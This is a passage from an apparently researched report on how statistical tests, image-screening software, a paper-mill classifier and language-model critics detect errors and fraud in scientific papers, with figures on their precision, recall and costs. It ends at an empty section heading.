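The overall excess disappears if every pair of variables in a trial is assumed to have a correlation of 0.8. Klang and Olsson point out that this figure is unrealistic, but no one can work out the right one from a printed table. They also found that the test flagged 34.6% of trials with more than seven baseline variables, compared with 18.9% of the rest. Correlation would produce that pattern, but so would real faults in randomisation, which are easier to detect with more variables.

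Rounding can also make different groups look identical. Average ages of 53.6 and 54.4, for example, both become 54 in a table without decimals. Carlisle's method uses simulation to allow for this, and Klang and Olsson found no significant difference between trials that reported more decimals and those that reported fewer.

### Duplicated images

Many biology papers present photographs as data. A Western blot, for example, shows proteins as dark bands, and the picture is the reader's main evidence that the experiment took place. If a paper uses the same picture for two different experiments, at least one label is wrong.

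In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) searched 20,621 papers from 40 journals for inappropriately duplicated images. Elisabeth Bik examined every paper by eye. Her two co-authors then reviewed the papers she flagged, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did 90.4% of the time. They found inappropriate duplication in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 29% of those papers, the worst problem was an identical copy, which can happen when someone inserts the wrong file. In 46%, two images overlapped after a shift, rotation or flip, and in 25%, someone had altered an image, for instance by copying a band or a cluster of cells within it. Bik and colleagues thought the last two kinds were more likely to involve misconduct because both take conscious effort, but did not claim to know anyone's intent.

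The total depends heavily on which duplications count as inappropriate. An earlier survey of 120 papers from three cancer journals had reported duplication in 24.2% of them. Bik and colleagues checked 427 papers from the same journals and found it in 6.8%. They had excluded pictures reused for the same experiment, which do not affect the results, while the earlier survey had counted many of these. Their own figure is probably too low, because they compared images only within a paper and so could not find a picture taken from another paper. They also had no way to estimate how many duplicates they had missed.

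Software can compare far more pairs of images than a person can. In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, Sholto David, a biologist who looks for image problems in his spare time, tested how much software adds to checking by eye. He checked all 715 of the journal's papers that had relevant images, first by eye and then with ImageTwin, a commercial program. He found duplications in 115 papers, or 16%. He had caught 74 of these (64%) by eye and found the other 41 only when he used the software.

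The program missed some papers too. Library Learning Space's *An algorithm that takes just seconds to scan a paper* (2023) reports that it found "almost all" of the 63 papers David had identified by eye, though his own figures imply 74. David's *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports* (2023) gives examples of what each method misses. He had overlooked cloned patches of tissue that were too subtle for the naked eye. The program can't match a picture copied from a paywalled paper that is missing from its library. David left another paper out of his count because he found no duplication in it, although someone appeared to have pasted enlarged cells into a tissue image and painted over the edges.

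These figures don't give the recall of either method, because nobody knows how many duplications both missed. The software pass was also David's second look at each paper, and a second look would probably have found something new even without a program. He judged every case himself and did not report how many of ImageTwin's flags were false. The 16% can't be generalized to other journals, because *Toxicology Reports* already had a reputation for such problems.

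Better evidence on false flags comes from nine journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. Evanko reports in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication* that editors ran 1,367 manuscripts through Proofig, a similar program, before acceptance. The editors reviewed the results and sent authors queries about 207 manuscripts. Twelve of the queries turned out not to concern a duplication, so the program and editors together had a precision of 94%. Authors called 131 of the duplications unintentional and said that they had made another 58 deliberately for presentation. In five cases they gave no explanation or were still investigating, and those manuscripts did not go forward. Authors have a reason to give innocent explanations, but if most duplications do have ordinary causes, even a confirmed one is weak evidence of fraud.

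AI-generated images are a growing gap in this kind of screening because they need not duplicate anything. Bik said in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* that ImageTwin and Proofig have trouble recognising AI-generated images and may wrongly flag low-contrast images from older papers.

### A classifier for paper-mill products

Paper mills are businesses that write research papers, often with invented data, and sell them to people who want publications. They appear to reuse templates, so their papers may resemble one another. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model to recognise this resemblance from titles and abstracts alone. The model, BERT, is small and sorts text into categories without writing explanations. It scores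 each sentence and flags papers based on their average score.

The team started with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database labels as paper-mill products. They added an equal number of presumably genuine papers and trained the model on 70% of the combined set. The model correctly classified 91% of the 551 papers held back for testing, flagging 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagging 4% of the genuine ones. A separate set of about 6,200 papers included suspected mill papers from image experts' lists. The model flagged 87% of the suspected papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine ones.

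The team then ran the model on 2.65 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.9%. They estimate that if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, around 30% of the flags are false at the 4% error rate. At the 1% rate, fewer than 10% would be false. But if only 3% of cancer papers come from mills, an earlier estimate for all of biology and medicine, about 60% of the flags would be false at the 4% rate.

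All these estimates are reliable only if the model wrongly flags ordinary papers as rarely as it flagged the genuine papers in the tests. That is doubtful because the genuine papers were not typical. To avoid including undetected mill papers, the team took a third of the training controls from Sweden, Finland and Norway and another third from four prestigious journals. A further 600 were among the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan. Many of the mill papers were Chinese, but only 101 of the controls, or 5%, came from Chinese institutions, and all of those had appeared in the same four journals. A model could therefore do well partly by learning what an ordinary Chinese cancer paper looks like.

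The model flagged 36% of the cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Some of the difference is probably real, since other evidence also links many paper-mill papers to Chinese institutions. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to recognize Chinese scientific writing, but they find its errors in testing somewhat reassuring. It wrongly flagged few genuine papers, and 90% of the mill papers it missed were Chinese, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests.

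This comparison is less reassuring than it looks. Half of the test papers were controls. If few of the controls were Chinese, as in training, then roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese for the overall share to reach 47%. A model that was equally likely to miss a mill paper from any country would then also have produced a figure of about 90%. The tests would also have included few genuine Chinese papers, making it hard to tell whether the model wrongly flags them. The team suggests assembling a large set of verified papers from ordinary Chinese laboratories, which would provide a better test.

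Stronger evidence suggests that the model detects something besides nationality. The model flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier studies had found to contain wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors. Showing how much of the 72% is due to country of origin would still require a comparison with sound papers from the same countries.

Rates of bad papers can differ between countries without any bias in the checker. In one large journal, Bik and colleagues found that papers from China had duplicated images 1.89 times as often as their share of publications would predict, and papers from the United States 0.60 times as often. But each paper in that count contains a pair of images that its authors can examine and explain, whereas an author whose abstract resembles other abstracts has nothing specific to answer. Three journals are now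 testing the classifier on submissions. Their editors never reject a paper on its score alone, but they also don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that paper mills can't adapt their templates.

### From a flag to the raw data

Telling whether a flagged fault was fraud usually requires evidence from outside the paper. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a study of trials in spine journals, also urges caution about trials that pass screening, and criticises an earlier study for suggesting that readers could generally assume the spine trials were genuine.

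Even if 70% of the classifier's flags are correct, a flag alone does not prove misconduct under the US rule, although the standard of proof is only that a charge be more likely true than not. The 70% is an average over a quarter of a million papers and depends on a guess about how many come from mills. It is not evidence of what a particular author did or intended, and the rule requires evidence of both. A request for the raw data needs much less justification, because an honest author can usually answer it by sending a file.

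In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an editor at the journal, describes 526 submitted trials that he assessed between February 2017 and March 2020. He obtained spreadsheets of individual patients' data on request for 153 of them. He found false data in 67 of the 153, or 44%, but in only 2% of the trials without a spreadsheet. He judged 40 of the 67 fatally flawed. He counted copied rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations as false data, whether or not anyone had intended to deceive. One spreadsheet contained repeated sequences of numbers, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

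Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for data only when something looked wrong, most often an improbable baseline table. He found false data in eight of those 16 cases. The journal then began asking routinely for data from the countries that submitted the most trials, and he found false data in 59 of the next 137 spreadsheets, or 43%, almost as high a share. Of all 73 trials in which he found false data, only 12 had a baseline p-value below .01, so a journal that asked for data only when the p-value was that low would have missed the other 61.

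Raw data are also harder to fake convincingly than summary tables. Two anaesthetists warned that dishonest authors could quite easily learn to produce baseline tables that pass Carlisle's test (Retraction Watch, 2017). A typical trial paper gives ten or so baseline averages, while the median spreadsheet that Carlisle received had more than 4,500 cells, any of which might form part of a suspicious pattern. Searching for those patterns takes time. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet, and noticed the medical student's repeated numbers only at the paper's fourth revision.

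The journal chose whom to ask for data, so the 44% does not estimate the rate among trials in general. The journal routinely asked authors from Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Carlisle saw spreadsheets for 56 of the 96 Chinese trials but for none of the 18 German ones, so he had little chance of finding false data in the German trials. He obtained only six from the United States and Switzerland combined, and found false data in five of them, though none that he considered fatal. He asks whether his own bias might have magnified the differences between countries, and admits he was readier to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before. He recommends that editors review individual patient data for every randomised trial before publishing it. Checks would then no longer depend on whether authors looked suspicious or came from a particular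 country.

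## Auditing published papers with language models

No program described so far would have caught the error that led volunteers to start building AI critics in late 2024. That year, Megan Liu and two co-authors published a study of flame retardants in household products made of black plastic, some of which comes from recycled electronics. They screened 203 products, analysed the 20 most likely to contain the chemicals, and estimated that someone who cooks with a contaminated utensil takes in 34,700 nanograms a day of one flame retardant, BDE-209. They then compared this with the US reference dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day, an intake that, as McGill University explains, is unlikely to carry any health risk. For an adult weighing 60 kg, they put the reference dose at 42,000 nanograms a day and wrote that the intake "would approach" it. The correct sum is

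7,000 × 60 = 420,000.

The estimated intake was therefore about 8% of the reference dose, not 83%.

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) corrected the multiplication in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* and changed the wording to "an order of magnitude lower". But the intake estimate of 34,700 nanograms a day was also wrong. In a second correction under the same title, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reported that they had misread the intake formula, which came from another group's 2018 study. The corrected intake is 7,900 nanograms a day, less than 2% of the reference dose. They maintain that their main finding stands because the study tested whether the products contained flame retardants, and they did. An AI critic could have found the multiplication error from the paper alone, but it would have needed the 2018 study to find the misread formula, an error the authors missed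 in their first correction.

Steve Newman started the Black Spatula Project in response to the multiplication slip, to learn how many errors language models can detect, how serious those errors are, and which models and instructions work best. Its volunteers test models on papers with known faults, including papers their authors withdrew from arXiv, and recruit experts to check the results. An early version went through about 500 papers, and YesNoError, a similar venture funded by its own cryptocurrency, soon followed. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* puts the project's rate of false alarms at around 10%. That could mean that 10% of its flags are wrong, or that it wrongly flags 10% of sound papers. The second would be much worse if few papers are faulty, because most flags could then be false.

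### Choices in building a critic

Some false flags come from converting papers to text. Most papers circulate as PDF files, and conversion can damage their formulas and tables, so the Black Spatula volunteers prefer LaTeX, the source format in which many mathematicians write. Bianchi and colleagues worked from PDFs and attribute most of their checker's false flags to faulty conversion or unusual notation. One paper contained a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The conversion dropped the root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/*n* as an error. Another paper clearly defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker treated it as something else, probably because other papers use the letter differently.

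A critic may also need material from outside the paper. Bianchi and colleagues' checker had no search tool, though it recognised from its training that a dataset described as having 30 million pairs has about 0.3 million. A user would still have to look that up. A critic can check more if it has access to code and results. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work, and recorded which output file each of 1.92 million reported numbers came from, so that a checker can trace a number in a table to its origin. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code.

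Black Spatula and YesNoError may analyse a paper several times, either to look for different kinds of error or to cross-check results, according to the journalist Elizabeth Gibney, whom lennxa quotes in *AI Checks Papers for Errors*. If each reading had an independent 60% chance of catching each error, two readings would catch 84% of errors and three would catch 94%. But a model tends to miss the same hard errors each time, so the real gain is smaller, and every extra reading can add false flags.

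Some designers have a second model try to refute each flag, to remove false ones. Bianchi and colleagues use GPT-5, an OpenAI model, for both detection and this check. AuditOwl, which Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, compares papers with their code and uses a separate pass to challenge its findings. A second model will sometimes throw out a correct flag, which lowers recall somewhat. The check also helps little where both models have the same weakness. For example, if both read the text with the missing root sign, the second cannot tell that the formula on the page was right.

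A critic that raises several flags per paper also has to grade them, or a wrong cross-reference will get as much attention as a broken proof. Bianchi and colleagues' second model marks the more serious mistakes as substantive. The human reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, but the checker had graded only 62 of those 86 that way. An editor who read only the checker's substantive flags would have missed the other 24, or 28%. One of them was a corollary that relied on a false rule about multiplying matrices, which the checker had graded as minor. The human reviewers also disagreed among themselves about what was substantive, so no grading system could have matched all of them.

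Checking papers with a language model costs far less than having people review what it flags. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, and heise online gives a range of 15 cents to several dollars for Black Spatula. At $0.50 each, checking 2,500 papers would cost $1,250. The audit of those 2,500 papers produced about 11,650 flags, and at ten minutes per flag a person would need more than 1,900 hours to review them, roughly a year of full-time work.

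### 2,500 papers on machine learning

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues published an audit of papers drawn at random from two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR, with about the same number from each year. Their language-model checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible errors per paper. Of these flags, 54% concerned mathematics or formulas, 31% the text, and the rest tables, figures and cross-references. Newer papers had more flags than older ones.

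| Venue | Papers | Flags per paper, earliest period | Flags per paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 |

Part of the 55% rise at NeurIPS may come from longer files. The conference began requiring appendices in the main PDF only in 2024, which gave the checker more text to search. When the team ran the checker on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, flags still increased over the years, as did the share of papers with a substantive flag, so length is not the whole explanation. Authors may have become more careless as deadlines tightened and submissions multiplied, or they may now fit more mathematics into ten pages. The checker may also raise more false flags on recent papers. The team can't rule this out because it did not measure precision for each year.

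The 83% precision is based on the team's own judgements, and the team had an interest in a good result. Many of the mistakes leave little room for biased judgement, though. One paper, for example, reports 500 optimisation steps in the text but 1,000 in the table. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation. The team examined flags only in papers with a substantive flag, about 27% of those audited. The checker's minor flags in the other 73% could be either more or less reliable.

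To measure recall, the team took five papers that its members had co-written and made three altered copies of each, with six planted errors per copy. Some of the 90 errors were simple miscalculations, and others took specialist knowledge to spot. The checker found an average of 60% of them over three runs. It did best on mathematics, at 67%, and worst on cross-references, at 54%, even though spotting a wrong cross-reference requires no expertise. Cross-references may be harder because the two places to compare can be many pages apart.

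These figures allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes the papers contain. If 83% of flags are correct across all the papers, an average paper has about 3.9 correctly flagged mistakes. If those are 60% of its mistakes, it has about 6.5 in total. Neither assumption is safe, because the team measured the 83% precision on an unusual group of papers and the 60% recall on errors it had invented. The estimate still suggests that missed mistakes outnumber false flags and that, as the team believes, the 4.66 flags per paper understate the number of mistakes.

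Most of the mistakes are minor, but a few are serious enough to invalidate a paper's main results. A 2020 paper on optimal control compared a policy that always takes one exact action with a policy that picks actions at random from a continuous range. Its proof required the ratio between the two policies' probabilities to stay below a fixed limit. But the random policy has zero probability of picking any one exact action, so the ratio doesn't exist. The checker found the mistake, and the human reviewer concluded that it invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

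The checker also tries to fix the mistakes it finds. On a subset of 240 confirmed mistakes, it offered fixes for 207 and replied "No immediate fix" to the other 33. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that this reply may itself be a sign of a serious problem. The reviewers accepted 157 of the fixes, which is 75.8% of those offered (the figure the study highlights) and 65% of all 240 mistakes.

### Counterexamples to published theorems

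Many of the flags on mathematics are objections to a step in a proof. Even if the objection is correct, the theorem may be true and only need a better proof. In the 2021 paper on graph neural networks, the checker had found only a bad step in the proof that different networks always get different summaries. A human reviewer then used two networks to show that the theorem is false. Each has two unlinked nodes, with values 0 and 2 in one network and 1 and 3 in the other. The theorem allows any update rule that never turns two different values into the same one, so the reviewer chose a rule that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. After the update, the old and new values together are 0, 1, 2 and 3 in both networks. The summary pools these values, so it is the same for both networks.

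A counterexample is stronger evidence than an opinion because it doesn't depend on trusting whoever produced it. A theorem typically claims that everything meeting certain conditions has some property. A single object that meets the conditions but lacks the property refutes it, and a reader can check both points without following the proof. Such an object may be very hard to find, but checking it is often quick. A model can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without taking any of the reader's time, provided that something tests each candidate before it is reported as an error.

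The MathArena project applied this to recent mathematics, as study co-author Tim Gehrunger describes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then verified and graded by severity. In an "edge" case, the author's intention is clear but the theorem fails when read literally. For example, a statement about all whole numbers might fail only for zero.

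| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Edge: a literal gap, clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |

The drop in major errors is based on only 39 papers with such errors in the earlier period and two in the later one. If the rate had stayed at 6%, about eight of the 137 newer papers would have had a major error, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would have been about 1%. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the true rate for the later months could easily be well above 1.5%. The evidence is stronger for the fall in the share of papers with any counterexample, from 64% to 39%.

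Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him they do this. The table fits this explanation, because detected major errors fell by three quarters, minor errors by almost half and edge cases by about a fifth, and authors will probably fix the serious problems first. He also suggests that AI may have written part of the newer work, and that models may be worse at detecting errors in arguments that a model produced. In that case, the newer papers could contain as many errors as the older ones.

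More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in those two months. If AI checks had removed every major error from a quarter of the papers and changed nothing in the others, the rate would have fallen only to about 4.5%. So either many more authors use AI than acknowledge it, or something else, possibly chance, contributed to the drop. Even if authors' checks explain the whole drop, the later figure is a poor measure of how sound the papers are, because an author who has already used a similar model to remove the errors it can find will leave mostly errors it can't. A better test would be to plant the same errors in proofs by people and by AI, and compare how many the model finds in each.

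Searching for counterexamples also can't reveal a gap in the proof of a true theorem, so a paper in which the model found no counterexample may still have an invalid proof. The method works poorly on claims that something exists or that something happens only for enormous numbers.

Nearly a year earlier, *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reported a much larger audit of mathematics papers, with far less verification. Rivin's system attempts its own proof of a paper's results, then judges both versions, with verdicts such as "paper wrong, model correct" or "both wrong". It flagged errors in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% on numerical analysis and 3.6% on geometric topology. Rivin, a mathematician, chose the field partly because he could judge the system's output. But he doesn't report that he or anyone else checked a sample of the flags, so the paper gives no estimate of how many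 were correct. The paper's figures also conflict. The abstract puts the number of papers audited at more than 37,000 and the conclusion at more than 65,000, while the results table adds up to about 49,000. The error rate for category theory is 6.1% in the table and 0% in the discussion.

Rivin's most striking examples are seven papers by Leonhard Euler, the eighteenth-century mathematician. For four of them, the system's verdict was "both wrong", meaning that its own attempt had failed too. For another, it judged Euler's argument incomplete, which is a weaker charge. One of the supposed refutations concerns when an infinite sum of powers of *x* has a finite expression. The system offers the powers 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and so on, and correctly gives their sum as (1 + *x*)/(1 − *x*³), but it describes the gaps between these powers as unbounded, when they alternate between 1 and 2. Whether the example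 refutes Euler depends on exactly what he claimed about the powers, which a mathematician should have checked in his text before the paper counted this as an error.

Rivin's error rates should not be compared with MathArena's, because the two audits used different models and different definitions of an error. MathArena's combined rate of major and minor errors for its earlier period was 36%, several times Rivin's rate for most fields. Unless people check a set of flagged errors from both audits, nobody can tell which rate is more accurate.

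### Rerunning a paper's experiments

Many claims in machine learning can't be checked by reasoning about a paper's text alone, because the evidence for them is the output of a program. In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, published an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the top 0.7% of 23,918 submissions. AI agents tried to rerun each paper's experiments: they downloaded the code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper's claims.

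*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that only 104 of the papers had public code, though SAI counts 105 complete reproductions. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, depending on how many checkable claims a paper needed to be included. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) counts only the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims and describes 58 of them as impossible to reproduce. But those 58 are the papers in which the agents reproduced no more than 40% of the claims, so some may have had more than a third of their claims confirmed.

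A paper can score low without being wrong. Suppose a paper makes ten claims, and the agent reruns the experiments behind three of them and gets matching results. The other seven need more computing power than the agent has. The paper scores 30%, close to the median, though the agent has found no error in it. When SAI left out experiments that its agents never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%, so a large part of the shortfall came from tests that produced no evidence. The rest included crashed code, missing files, broken links to other software, and results that did not match the paper. Only a mismatch gives a reason to doubt the result, and even then the agent may have set something up incorrectly. Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

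Two of SAI's examples show the difference. One paper advertised a method that trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. In the released model, 6.31% of the parameters had been trained, about eight times as many. Unless the authors released the wrong file, the advertised figure is false. Another paper contained a table of reliability scores from a judge model, but its public code included neither the judge nor any script that could produce the scores. The table may be accurate, but outsiders have no way to check it.

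Rerunning a paper also costs far more than reading it. SAI estimates a median of about $8,900 to rerun one paper in full at Google Cloud's list prices. The estimate exceeds $100,000 for 17 papers and is almost $2.2 million for one. At the median price, rerunning one paper costs as much as having Bianchi and colleagues' checker read almost 18,000 papers.

A public challenge that summer attempted many more papers on much smaller budgets. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it, according to its *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Participants used AI agents to test a paper's claims one at a time, and an automated judge checked their logs. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. The judge accepted at least one claim as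 verified in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). It counted at least one claim as false or contested in 23%. But independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and many tests ran at a smaller scale than the original experiments. When two teams disagree, at least one of their verdicts may reflect how they ran the test. A critic that reruns code should therefore report the settings it used, so that readers can judge whether a negative result comes from the claim or from the way it was tested.

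AuditOwl uses less computation. It mostly inspects the code, and for about half of its findings it writes a small program that tests the point in question. Iversen and colleagues ran it on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, and it found 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Eleven machine-learning researchers judged 120 of the findings and considered only two incorrect and another ten trivial. This precision of 98% is much higher than the 83% that Bianchi and colleagues found, but what AuditOwl reports is also typically more modest. It identifies a place where the code is incomplete or does something other than what the paper describes, and gives the location of both passages, so a person can confirm the discrepancy in minutes. Finding out whether the discrepancy changes the paper's results may still require a computationally intensive rerun. For only 8% of the papers,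 AuditOwl found code that produces every result it tried to trace.

### Boiling points in an old database

Rerunning code won't expose an error in the data that went into it. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are good at spotting errors in reference databases and in papers published decades ago. In one case it describes, Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using AI to predict the boiling points of molecules when a prediction disagreed with a chemistry database from about 75 years ago. Pios first suspected the model, and concluded that the database was wrong only after checking the original publications by hand. A further search with AI found another wrong boiling point, from a measurement about a century old that chemists had treated as authoritative.

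Other researchers had used these values for decades, so comparing papers with one another would have revealed no disagreement. The prediction was useful because it gave Pios a reason to open the original sources. 程 gives no count of the clashes in which the old value turned out to be right, so the case doesn't show how often such flags are correct.

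## Measuring how many errors a critic misses

Pios's two wrong boiling points were found because someone looked for them. The same database may contain other wrong values, and counting correct flags would not reveal them. To measure recall, researchers need a list of a paper's errors before the critic reads it, and they have to make that list themselves. They can collect papers whose errors were discovered later, plant errors, or compare the critic with human reviewers of the same manuscript. Each method gives an incomplete list and misses different errors, which is one reason published recall figures for language models range from about 1% to 99%.

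### Errors that came to light later

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (May 2025) introduced SPOT, a test made up of 83 published papers containing 91 errors that led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1% of the errors. Its precision was 6.1%, so about 94% of its flags matched none of the 91 errors.

That precision figure may be too low, because some unmatched flags may be real errors that nobody had listed. For example, after the first correction to the black-plastic study, a test built from published corrections would have counted a flag on the misread intake formula as false.

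Papers withdrawn from arXiv are a larger source of real errors, because their authors often leave a note explaining the withdrawal. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tests that used these papers. Zhang and Abernethy, who ran one in 2025, acknowledged that the notes are often ambiguous and may not identify the exact error. If a note says only that the main result is wrong, a scorer can't tell whether the critic found the error that led to the withdrawal or a different one. SPOT used people to identify each error, which is more reliable but too slow for a large collection.

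*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a more recent test on arXiv mathematics papers whose authors later corrected them. Two AI checkers each had eight attempts at every paper and still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also raised several flags per paper that matched none of the known errors. Recall of about 60% is far better than SPOT's 21%, but the two tests used different papers, so the difference doesn't measure how much the models improved in between.

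Real errors are the closest match to what a critic would encounter in use, but the known ones are an unrepresentative sample. Authors remove many obvious mistakes before they publish, so the ones that survive are probably harder to spot than average. But the errors that someone has noticed are probably easier to spot than those no one has. The correction may also be in a model's training data, so the model could be reproducing it instead of finding the error independently. Using only corrections published after the training data was collected avoids this but leaves fewer papers to test on.

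### Planting errors

Researchers who plant errors in papers know where each error is and can make as many as they need. Xi and colleagues began with 623 papers accepted by the 2025 ICML conference. They chose peer-reviewed papers to reduce the chance of unknown serious errors, and recent ones so that the originals were less likely to be in the models' training data. A language model then rewrote passages in each paper to invalidate one of its main claims, and filters removed trivial edits. This produced 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error.

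Each of five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its top three passages 19.2% of the time and its top ten 39.1% of the time. The limit on the number of passages matters because a critic could otherwise reach 100% by listing the whole paper.

Whoever plants the errors determines how hard they are to find. Litvak planted errors in ten psychology papers, but the models found the first set so easily that it could not show which models were better. The replacement set, drawn from a list of 62 error types, included deletions as well as false statements. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of these 100 errors. Both sets used the same papers, so the drop came entirely from the choice of errors.

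Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the study's registration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors measured many things and reported only those that gave significant results. A careful reviewer would ask about the omission. To notice a missing sentence, a critic has to know what the paper should have contained, because there is no false statement that could contradict the rest of the paper.

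Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the models' training data ended. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as contradictions, and each kind came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error might be a mismatch in the second decimal place between the abstract and the body, and a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100. Three of the strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. Two small open models trained on human reviews found less than 3% of all errors, even though those reviews came from machine learning, one of the two fields tested.

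In all these newer tests, it is mostly language models that decide whether a flag describes the planted error. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies, which all agreed on 93.5% of first-round verdicts. But models that agree may share a mistake, and a person checked the verdicts for only one paper. Litvak spot-checked a few cases. A lenient judge would inflate a critic's recall by giving it credit for a vague complaint about the right section.

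### Prompts, tools and figures

The same model can miss few errors or most of them, depending on its instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, with both prompts. The table shows the share of planted errors found in each test.

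| System | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Claude Code more than doubled its recall when it got the detailed instructions instead of the short request, with the same model and tools. Having the tools didn't improve recall until the instructions made the agent use them. In the astrophysics test, the agent only read the paper and replied when it got the short request. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 multi-line Python scripts to check calculations.

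Claude Code did not open any of the cited papers, even with the detailed instructions, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, the team's own system, must retrieve and read them, and it found 46.7%. This advantage disappeared in machine learning. General knowledge of the field was enough to spot more of the citation errors there, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, and the models also seemed to have learned the literature better. Reading the sources probably matters most in fields that the model has learned least about.

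Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested whether models find more errors when they can see a paper's figures. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and checked that each could be detected, usually from original evidence left elsewhere in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still gave 2.25. With an ordinary review prompt, two models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding an instruction to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%.

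Giving the models the papers' figures lowered their detection of errors. With the ordinary prompt, one model's recall fell from 11% to 6% and the other's from 18% to 14%, while both gave the papers higher scores. Neither model reliably checked a claim against the figure that contradicted it, and half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

These results are weak evidence about current critics. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, the two critics tested, are older open models, and Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged the reviews. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92% of them, so poor judging probably doesn't explain the low recall. We don't know whether newer models also do worse with figures, and finding out would require tests that supply more than text.

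Using several different models catches more errors than running one model several times. When Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeats found no new errors, but pooling the output of all the systems raised the number caught from 71 to 93. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also planted errors and covered eight arXiv subject areas. Its best single configuration found 71.6% of the errors, almost the same share as Litvak's.

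The extra recall required much more reading. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked the remaining comments.

### Comparison with human reviewers

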